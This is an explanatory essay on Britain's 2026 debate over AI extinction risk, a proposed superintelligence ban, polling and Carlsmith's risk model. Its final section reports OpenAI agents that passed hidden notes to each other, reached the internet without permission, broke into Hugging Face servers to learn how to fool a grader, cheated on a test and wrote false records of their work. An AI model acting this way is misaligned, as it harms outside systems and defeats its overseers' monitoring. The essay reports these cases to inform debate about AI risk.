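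If all this is right, a ban would sacrifice little compared with what it prevents. ControlAI welcomes specialised AI for science and medicine in its statement, so that only superintelligence itself would be given up. In practice the line between the two is blurred, because the precursor skills appear in general-purpose models that their developers also expect to help with science and medicine. Someone who thinks superintelligence would cure most diseases will also see forgoing it as a serious loss, though probably not one that outweighs a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

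The argument also explains why Narayan's answer did not satisfy the campaigners. He saw many hard steps between the incidents of 2026 and the end of humanity. They see one big step, building a superintelligence, and think the rest would follow easily, because a system that can get round the army and the intelligence services can also get round a better-protected hospital network. So they and the minister disagree more about whether anyone is close to building a superintelligence than about what it could do.

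### What a British ban could achieve

The government turned the bill down, saying it was not the right approach, but did not dismiss the danger. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day of Sobel's speech, that the government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A month later, Breese found ministers struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover.

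The main practical objection, which Narayan had put to MPs in July, is that Britain cannot stop foreign developers. The government repeated it when it rejected the kill switch in the week of Sobel's speech. It said that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available or somebody developed it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The objection applies even more strongly to the ban. Under clause 38 of the draft, work carried out wholly abroad is not an offence, so an American or Chinese laboratory could build a superintelligence at home without breaking British law. Google DeepMind is the company most likely to be affected by the ban, and it could move the relevant research out of London.

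Ministers also feared losing influence. In the Lords debate in January, the government replied that Britain's resilience depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world", and that it mattered who built the models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister listed more than £500 million for British start-ups and five AI growth zones as part of the plan. In the government's view, a ban would remove Britain from the small group of countries with any say over AI.

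Sobel partly accepts the first objection. He wrote that his bill might not deliver an international agreement "on its own", but that it would make the government face the threat. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* likewise describes a domestic ban as a first step towards a treaty. The draft would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspections (clause 32), to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting about it every six months (clause 33), and to keep a plan for the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services in case somebody builds a superintelligence anyway (clause 34). The treaty should also allow its members to put pressure on countries that stay out. These duties make the bill more than a gesture, but the government could fulfil them and still be far from an agreement.

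The campaigner Sobel responds to the fear of falling behind by arguing that a superintelligence would not be a weapon a country could "possess and wield", and would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If so, Britain would give up nothing useful by renouncing it, and the United States and China would have the same selfish reason to stop. A treaty banning superintelligence would then be easier to reach than most arms control agreements, which require each side to give up weapons that work.

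A ban then depends on whether other governments believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it will see a decisive advantage and will not want a rival to build it first. Donald Trump's position is close to this. Ahmed reported that the president thought slowing American laboratories would give China a significant advantage, and that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win. ControlAI has also been briefing politicians in Washington, and the Sanders and Casar bill would create the sort of ban that Sobel wants, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. For now, a coalition of the willing would not include the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

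## Optimists, and critics who reject both camps

Hardly anyone in British politics admits to boomerism. The Starmer government came closest to it in 2025. A former aide told Crowther that Starmer responded to existing AI tools by asking "why aren't we using it everywhere?" A Labour source said Number 10 told cabinet ministers to go "all in" on AI in their departments when the AI Opportunities Action Plan came out that January.

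### The case for going faster

The optimists promised savings. A government-commissioned report found that more digital technology and AI could save 4 to 7 per cent of public spending, and Starmer spoke of savings and productivity gains of up to £45 billion a year. The report's estimate covered digital technology in general, so it does not show what AI alone would save. A former Labour adviser told Crowther that the £45 billion figure was too big and "not realistic". When Crowther raised this doubt with Narayan, he did not defend the figure and said he was "much more interested in the execution".

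They also promised growth. Narayan said that investment in AI had driven 40 per cent of American growth so far in 2025, and he wanted Britain to benefit too. This is weak evidence for his plan, which was for Britain to excel at using AI, because spending on data centres adds to growth whether or not anyone finds the AI useful. His argument from history is better. The internet and the smartphone did little for British growth, which he blamed on Britain investing far less in technology than the United States. If he is right, caution does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody counts the patients whom a hospital with better systems would have treated.

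Antonio Weiss, another former Labour adviser, told Crowther that the government should not wait for more evidence, because existing evidence already showed real benefits and delay could waste a "massive opportunity". Industry figures were telling ministers that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, said the government would struggle to carry out its plan "without broad support". But one junior minister said that all departments worried about "massive unintended consequences" from the rush.

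The optimists' last argument is that rival countries will press ahead with AI even if Britain holds back. Starmer did not want Britain to fall behind in a global race, and the government made the same argument against a moratorium on superintelligence in the Lords debate of January 2026. The argument is stronger for building AI than for using it. A country that builds no frontier models has little say over them, as Narayan complained, but a hospital in Leeds is no worse off if a hospital in Ohio uses AI to read scans faster.

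The British optimists were mostly talking about what existing tools could do for hospitals and offices, while the people who signed the letter to Burnham were talking about superintelligence, which nobody has built. A person could want both AI in every hospital and a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI says roughly this when it welcomes specialised AI for medicine. Because the two positions are compatible, it is hard to say where the middle ground between boomerism and doomerism would be.

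### Pinker's argument against extinction

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, attacks doomerism more directly, because he thinks the reasoning behind it is bad. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI built to make paperclips consumes human bodies as raw material. Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* His main example was *AI 2027*, a forecast that the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe it is safe, then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

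Pinker also makes fun of the date, since the forecasters had called 2027 their most likely year and it was then six weeks away. This is unfair because the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 must refer to an earlier stage of the story.

Alexander replied to the September letter on 6 October, before the long essay appeared, but his reply deals with several of the essay's premises. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) compares the two men's positions in a satire written in Rand's voice. Some of the paraphrases below come from that satire and may be slightly distorted for comic effect.

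Pinker's first premise is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that each generation of GPT models had plainly been more intelligent than the last, and that there was no good reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human level. He added that the skills improve together, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

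Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker had guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple sums about trophies on a table. GPT-4 could do them, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Alexander clearly has the stronger argument on this half of the premise. The other half, about observation and experiment, still holds, because a mathematical proof doesn't require a laboratory, while taking over the world presumably would. But the need for experiments would only slow a machine down, and it would only have to know more than the people trying to stop it to be dangerous.

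The second premise is that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. An editor introducing Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quoted his older remark that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Natural selection gave some primates a desire to dominate, and nobody has bred machines that way. The point was still central in November 2026, when Shermer (2026) introduced an interview with Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

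Pinker is probably right about this, but his point does not answer the people he is arguing with. By Robbins's account, Alexander worries that a machine can end up with goals its builders did not intend. Even without a lust for power, such a machine will usually be better able to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it has more money and computing power and nobody switches it off.

Third, Pinker argues that AI's dependence on chips that people make and electricity that people generate protects people. Alexander thinks people will give up that control. The passage of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes already describes this, since the AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. The dependence is real today, so it is a good argument against extinction next year, but a much weaker one against extinction after a decade in which companies have automated their factories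 and power stations.

Pinker's fourth objection is to numerical estimates like Alexander's one in four, which Robbins quotes him as calling "moods with decimal points". The complaint is fair, since nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to work out a rate. But it also applies to low estimates, such as Narayan's "pretty low-probability", and Pinker needs some support for his own confidence other than the lack of data.

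A criticism of method that Pinker has made for years underlies all four premises. In an early version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people worried about AI of building long chains of abstract reasoning and "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Narayan made much the same objection with his "logical loops". According to Robbins, Pinker thinks AI is dangerous and proposes safeguards, including liability for harm and a state-backed industry regulator. Robbins adds that Pinker and Alexander both want AI regulated but not banned, although Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails. Many readers would call Alexander a doomer, but on this account he does not want today's AI banned, and Pinker, his best-known opponent, wants more regulation than Britain has.

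### "Two sides of the same coin"

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think that doomers and AI enthusiasts, whom they call "boosters", are making the same mistake. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, repeat the argument of Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well "if we play our cards right". The groups disagree only about how worried to be on the way. If Bender and Hanna are right, a minister who looks for a position between the two has already accepted the main belief they share.

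The belief is useful to the companies, because a warning that a product could end the world is also a claim that the product is extremely powerful, and it gives the firm that makes it a reason to be involved when governments write the rules. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect, likewise calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Bender and colleagues complain that policymakers "who should know better" are falling for it. They also recommend an interview in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru says that the talk of doom is "meant to distract us".

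This describes the heads of some AI companies quite well, but not Sobel or ControlAI, who want a ban because they think superintelligence is not inevitable. It is also hard to see how companies would gain from a bill under which their staff could go to prison for life.

Recent events also count against the claim that AI is not really powerful. Bender and colleagues repeat the book's verdict that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is "thin", or even nonexistent, and they recommend an article by Eryk Salvaggio disputing the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment" in July. But the agents did get into Hugging Face's systems, even if "escaped" may well be the wrong word for what a program does, and an AI has solved Navier–Stokes. A critic can accept that these systems are powerful and still doubt that they will kill everyone, as Pinker does.

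This leaves a good reason to distrust the people warning about AI, but it doesn't settle whether they are right. Josh Marshall, editor of the American political site Talking Points Memo, saw this difficulty in *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. He doubted the people spreading the alarm but agreed that the risks might be real anyway, and he was not sure who the reliable narrators were. He found good sense in a report by RAND, a research organisation close to the American military. The report recommended that developers make sure new systems are safe before building or releasing them, and that public institutions have a part in the decisions. That would take some power away from the companies, which Bender and Hanna should like, and people wouldn't first have to agree on how powerful AI is.

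British groups that work on present harms are usually less hostile to the technology. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Crowther that pressure from politicians could lead to "techno-solutionism", treating every problem as one that technology can solve. She said nobody in the public sector had "a bird's eye view" of which kinds of AI it was trying out, where, and with what effect. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, was more concerned about what the government buys and from whom, because the public suspects it of putting American companies' wishes first.

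These complaints are about how the government adopts AI, and it could address them while continuing to adopt it. Parker said that making AI fit for purpose, and getting people to see it as legitimate, would "probably take time". Bender and colleagues recommend books about resisting AI and a podcast on which they practise ridicule. A better register of pilot schemes would not satisfy someone who thinks that AI is a con. The institute's position also seems closer to public opinion. In its survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the share of people who said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI had risen by 10 percentage points since 2022–23.

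### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Several critics go further and say that talk of extinction makes present harms worse. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks but wrote that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had worsened the situation. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, blamed AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" for worsening mundane dangers such as an OpenAI agent's breach of an online portal of Medicare, a public health insurance scheme.

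The portal is an awkward example for the claim that attention to distant risks crowds out work on present harms. An agent breaking into a government website is a present harm, but it is also the kind of incident that people worried about loss of control want investigated. Better security and compulsory accident reporting would help with both concerns. If distant risks crowd anything out, it is more likely to be work on discrimination. Checking whether a recruitment program is unfair to women does nothing to stop a superintelligence, so the two kinds of work could compete for the same officials and time in Parliament.

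Relations between the people who work on the two kinds of risk are poor. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discovered that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other", only months after thinking their names meant much the same thing. The two communities need not be rivals. As a backbencher, Narayan wanted a "yes, and" debate about catastrophic and nearer risks. Such a debate would not create more parliamentary time, but one law can cover both subjects, as the European Union's AI Act does with rules for AI in recruitment and separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

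Britain's record gives the critics some support. In February 2025 the government told AISI not to work on bias. That autumn, insiders told Crowther that the AI bill then expected in 2026 would probably cover only the most extreme risks, which would have left discrimination and faulty public services to existing law. But ministers justified the change to AISI's work by citing crime and national security, not extinction. The bill had not displaced other work either, because it had still not arrived in late September 2026, when Narayan was saying that he would not pass one for its own sake. The same insiders had said that the government would stay focused on rapid adoption and growth. The optimists' programme therefore looks like a bigger competitor for British ministers' attention than the fear of extinction, and it competed with work on both extreme risks and harms such as discrimination.

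## How common alarm was, and whether it does harm

Narayan's complaint of too much doomerism in Westminster is partly a claim that it is fairly common there. The obvious people to count are those who signed the letter to Burnham, since they wanted the strictest measure on offer.

Stan puts the number of signatories at "more than 70". The House of Commons has 650 seats and the House of Lords has recently had around 800 members, so 70 signatories would be roughly one in twenty (4.8 per cent) of about 1,450 parliamentarians. The Lords has no fixed size, but fifty peers more or fewer would change that share by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

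ControlAI's older and milder statement had more support. By 5 May 2026, 93 members of the two Houses had signed it, or 6.4 per cent. The campaign had grown quickly. In December 2025 a supporter wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that more than 100 politicians backed it, and the total had passed 110 when Andrea, of ControlAI, wrote *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. Both totals include members of the devolved legislatures. If about three-quarters of the supporters sat at Westminster in December, as in May, the share of Westminster members who had signed rose from about 5 per cent to 6.4 per cent over those five months.

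The number of parliamentarians backing the statement then levelled off. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" on 30 July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. About three-quarters as many backed the September letter, which asked for a ban.

Other causes have won support from many more MPs than ControlAI has. lgonza compared it with eight British campaigns. One of them, for a Climate and Nature Bill, had gained the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers since 2020, and Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law in the 2000s, although signing a motion commits an MP to very little. ControlAI recruited unusually fast for a small group with a subject few politicians had heard of, but it still ended up with about one MP in fifteen.

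### What a signature shows

Signing ControlAI's statement is weak evidence of doomerism in the strict sense, because the statement only reports other people's warnings about extinction, and anyone can sign it without having a view on the odds. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that the world faced an existential risk, but she also complained that Britain was "being left behind" in developing AI. For her, success would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as official recognition that superintelligence is a security threat. Much of that would fit into Narayan's middle ground.

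Signatures could also understate the alarm. Ministers cannot publicly back a bill that the government opposes, and other politicians may have kept quiet to avoid looking foolish. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a ControlAI campaigner recalls showing a draft of the statement to several MPs and their staff, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. More than 100 politicians later did, but the warning suggests that signing felt risky. Most parliamentarians had also never attended one of the group's briefings. The briefings won over about half of the undecided, but that rate would not hold for Parliament as a whole, because people who agree to a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation.

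A survey of MPs would avoid some of these problems, but the most useful one dates from 2023, when YouGov polled MPs for Appraise, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 per cent of MPs felt optimistic about AI, while 23 per cent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. More than two-thirds lacked confidence in British regulators' ability to deal with it, Verdict reported. About half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to the Commons, though, and the survey came before the incidents of 2026.

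Counting members may be the wrong approach anyway, because a few dozen determined ones can take up a lot of parliamentary time. lgonza reports that by May 2026 the campaign had led to two debates in the Lords, and that the committee that gives backbench MPs time for debates had approved another on the risks of advanced AI. A minister who has to respond to such debates will hear more alarm than the average MP does.

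He will also hear a lot from the industry. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers in DSIT, Narayan's old department, held at least 314 meetings about AI with companies in the industry and their allies, about five a week. lgonza counted almost nine industry voices for every other voice in the department's AI meetings. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total. These figures make it unlikely that doomers had crowded out everyone else in the part of Westminster that made AI policy, though they end before the alarm of autumn 2026, and meetings with companies like Google could also have included warnings about AI.

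### The parties

ControlAI names 44 MPs on its published list of supporters. The table sorts them by the party they were elected for in 2024.

| Party | MPs elected in July 2024 | Signed ControlAI's statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| SNP | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
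| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The other two supporters came from Northern Ireland's Alliance Party and SDLP. Most or all of the MPs in three small parties supported the statement, but hardly any in the main opposition party did. It is easier to sign up a whole party when it has four MPs, and agreement among colleagues probably helped.

Names on a list do not amount to a party policy. The lines between the parties were still unclear in December, when PoliticsHome published *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). What each party's politicians had done gives a rough idea of where it stood:

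- **Labour** was divided between its leadership and some of its backbenchers. The government had refused the ban, but by 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), was calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Labour MPs supplied more than half the signatures in the Commons, and one of them wrote the bill's case for the House.
- **The Conservatives** had founded the AI Safety Institute and declined to regulate while in power. John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary, is one of the three MPs who signed. Several Conservative peers did too.
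- **The Liberal Democrats** had only one MP on the list, yet it was a Liberal Democrat, Charlie Maynard, who pressed Narayan in July to give AISI legal powers. A party can want strict regulation without joining a campaign about extinction.
- **Reform UK** had nobody on the list. That is thin evidence, since an MP may decline to sign for any number of reasons, or never have had the email.
- **The Greens** were the most united of the parties that stand across England, with all four of the MPs they elected in 2024 behind binding regulation.
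- **The SNP** had a majority of its MPs on the list, and some of its politicians also signed the letter for a ban.

The parties' voters also differ over whether to tax AI. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK?* found that in May 2026, 47 per cent of Britons supported a tax on AI and 20 per cent opposed it. Support was between 55 and 58 per cent among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, 38 per cent among Conservative voters and 34 per cent among Reform voters. These figures are a guide to how each party might argue about AI, but a poor measure of how frightened its voters are, since someone who never thinks about extinction may want to tax AI because it takes jobs.

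Select committees, where MPs of different parties write reports together, were asking for tougher rules by the autumn. Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and he and three of its other 11 members are on ControlAI's list. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems, though alarm about extinction should be visible in this committee's work if it had taken over any part of Parliament. According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. The committee had settled its report by 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, so it was hardly reacting to him.

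The Business and Trade Committee, which had taken on science and innovation after the break-up of DSIT, sounded more alarmed. It opened an inquiry in October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that Parliament could not give companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). All of this came after Narayan's remark, so he cannot have been complaining about it, but it suggests that his complaint did not persuade the MPs who oversee his work.

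### The public

British voters are gloomy about AI, at least in general terms. For *AI and the future of work*, researchers at King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over from 16 to 22 April 2026, asking how far they agreed with a series of statements. Forty-eight per cent said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, 41 per cent were afraid of it, and only 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. Between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each statement.

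*UK Compass*, a survey with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, found that 69 per cent of adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19 per cent were excited. It also found that 65 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 2 per cent too slowly. In its commentary, AI is a technology the public "did not ask for". This is campaigning language, so the questions may be somewhat slanted, but slant probably does not explain all of the 50-point gap between concern and excitement.

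Most of the concern in these polls is about things other than extinction. Seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), which reports more results from the April survey. Half thought the impact would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. Nearly six in ten agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Narayan can hardly call worry about jobs doomerism, since he has said that people were right to be worried about them.

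When Britain's official statistics body, the ONS, asked about harm from AI in June 2026, 81 per cent of adults mentioned the difficulty of telling whether news is fake, 77 per cent the use of personal data without consent, and 63 per cent a greater chance of cybercrime. People most often named the cost of living, the NHS and the economy as the most important issues facing the country.

Extinction has been a minority concern for some time. In the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023, YouGov asked Britons what came to mind first about AI. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that it was the risk to humanity's survival for 18 per cent and the effect on everyday life, such as jobs, for 50 per cent. People take the danger more seriously when a pollster raises it. In an older YouGov survey, *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see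 artificial*, 64 per cent wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, level with the share for volcanoes and tsunamis and well below the shares for nuclear threats and pandemics.

None of these figures measures support for a ban on superintelligence, which is a much stronger demand than regulation. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still want Britain to build more of it. The gap between the public's 69 per cent and Parliament's 5 per cent also doesn't show how much calmer MPs are than voters, because signing a public letter might carry a political risk that telling a pollster you are concerned does not. But if "too much" means more gloom than voters feel, the polls don't support Narayan's complaint.

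### What would make it too much

One parliamentarian in twenty calling for a ban could be too many if the danger is negligible, and too few if Hubinger's estimate of one in ten is right. Whether there is too much alarm also depends on how much harm it does and whether it does any good.

In principle, lowering the chance of extinction by even one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average. That would justify a lot of alarm, but only if alarm lowers the chance at all. The same reasoning would also excuse almost any amount of panic about any disaster that nobody can rule out, so it makes sense to look for actual harms before deciding that alarm does little harm.

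The main harm to check for is lower adoption of AI. Showing that alarm causes it would require evidence that talk of extinction lowers trust in AI and that distrust reduces its use.

There is a little evidence that warnings about AI make people more worried. In September 2026, during a week of such warnings, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But AI agents had also been breaking into other people's computers that summer, and the rise in worry could have come from those incidents as easily as from anyone's speeches. The 2023 survey is evidence against the claim. The share of people who thought first of human survival was essentially the same as the last time YouGov had asked, despite what the pollster called an "apocalyptic focus" on the front pages.

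The second step looks weaker. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026, half of Britons were using AI every week, and their worries did not appear to be stopping them. In the King's survey from April, 43 per cent of people expected to use AI in future and 26 per cent did not, even though nearly half would rather avoid it. People often use things they dislike, especially when an employer or a website gives them little choice.

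King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 per cent deliberately limited their use, mainly over privacy and security. That is a problem if Britain wants to lead the world in adopting AI. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's, said that people needed to be able to choose when AI is applied to them and to opt out where it matters. A quieter debate about superintelligence would not reassure someone who worries about where their medical records go. Three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, and that low opinion has little to do with Westminster either.

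The evidence that alarm about extinction reduces the use of AI in Britain is therefore weak. To find such an effect, researchers would have to show warnings to only some people and compare how much AI each group then used, or track the same people's use before and after an event like Coxon's post. A one-time survey cannot distinguish people whom the warnings frightened from people who never liked AI.

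The claims about AI safety and investment are mostly assertion. A Lords committee made a complaint similar to Narayan's while the Conservatives were in power, arguing that the government's narrow focus on the safety of large language models put Britain at risk of falling behind. Tech Monitor reported that this surprised industry observers, who pointed out that Britain regulated AI lightly. If talk of safety was driving investors away at that time, they were not responding to a law. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer made the opposite claim, that investors and innovators needed an AI bill as much as consumers did (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Neither the committee nor the peer gave figures that would settle the question.

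Some politicians blame weak regulation for the loss of public trust in AI. The same peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", and said that anyone who wanted growth and public trust had to stop waiting to see what happened. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) similarly argued that AI has to spread through the economy for Britain to benefit from it, and that this will not happen if people do not trust it. The committee said recent incidents with AI agents had damaged that trust.

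Polls offer this argument some support. Horton (2026), in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*, reports strong backing for tighter regulation in the King's survey, and in an older YouGov study 68 per cent of people had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes' survey, most people said that regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. This is more direct evidence than anything on the other side, because it records what people say would reassure them. But people who say a law would reassure them may not use AI more once Parliament has passed one, and half the country already uses it every week without one.

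The committee and the minister agree that Britain needs people to trust AI. If the committee is right that the incidents damaged that trust, ministers would have to prevent further incidents to restore it, and asking MPs to sound calmer would not address the cause.

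## What the evidence says about loss of control and extinction

Narayan's view that extinction is unlikely depends on how hard the "logical loops" he mentioned to Ahmed really are. An argument of this kind needs roughly six steps:

1. Someone builds AI systems capable enough to overpower people.
2. Those systems pursue aims that differ from ours.
3. They get the opportunity to act on those aims, for instance through the internet, money or machinery.
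4. People fail to notice them, or fail to stop them in time.
5. The harm spreads across the world.
6. Nobody survives it.

The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. Six steps at 50 per cent each give about 1.6 per cent, which is low enough for someone to agree with the minister. At 80 per cent each they give about 26 per cent, which is within Alexander's estimate of one in five to one in three, and at 90 per cent they give about 53 per cent. The number of steps is therefore little help in estimating the risk unless we also know how likely each one is.

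### Carlsmith's six premises

The method comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. To estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, he gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
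| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making ones that merely look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Several reviewers worked through the same premises and reached answers ranging from well under 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. The method makes it possible to see which premises they disagree on.

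One objection is that the steps are not independent. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of the six steps has an 80 per cent chance if it is hard and a 20 per cent chance if it is easy. Each step then has an average chance of 50 per cent, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6 per cent. But the correct method is to multiply the steps within each case first, which gives 26 per cent and almost zero, and then average the results. That gives about 13 per cent, eight times as high. Carlsmith's wording avoids this mistake in principle, because it asks for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. In practice, it is difficult to accept three alarming premises and then judge the fourth as if they were true.

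Splitting a claim into steps can also bias the estimate downwards, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95 per cent, and each extra step shrinks the product. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the next summer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, called this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". Things with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so one surprise does not refute the method, but it is uncomfortable that Silver's figure is close to what six steps at 50 per cent each would give.

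The sequence may also have more than one chance to occur, because several companies are building these systems at once and the risk can continue from year to year. A danger with a 1 per cent chance each year has almost a 10 per cent chance over a decade.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is still worthwhile. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to be true, and a scenario like *AI 2027* has many details. Splitting the scenario into steps corrects for that tendency. Narayan is right that the steps matter, but he needs evidence that some of them are improbable, and a good deal of evidence about the early ones emerged in 2026.

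### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the trouble began in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared storage system. Some also reached the internet, which they were not supposed to do. A team at OpenAI noticed both in late May, but the managers who handled the later emergency did not understand what was going on. On 4 July the agents' traffic disabled the storage system. Staff rebuilt it, wiping the agents' message board without knowing how much it mattered, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

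The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and almost all the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack two days later. It said that none of its customers' data was affected.

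Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, non-profits that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the board carried more than 70,000 messages.

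Within four hours, the agents had found a cheat that gave the right answer to any task on the test. But they had also read a paper describing the test, and they reasoned that the automatic marker would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that joined the attack on a real company did so to learn how the marker worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the marker did not check for cheating, so it would have accepted their answers without the attack.

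The agents also worked on hiding their cheating, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on monitoring. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples Greenblatt describes were small tests that a reader would easily notice, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the marker. But a technique for fooling a marker would also work on a human reader.

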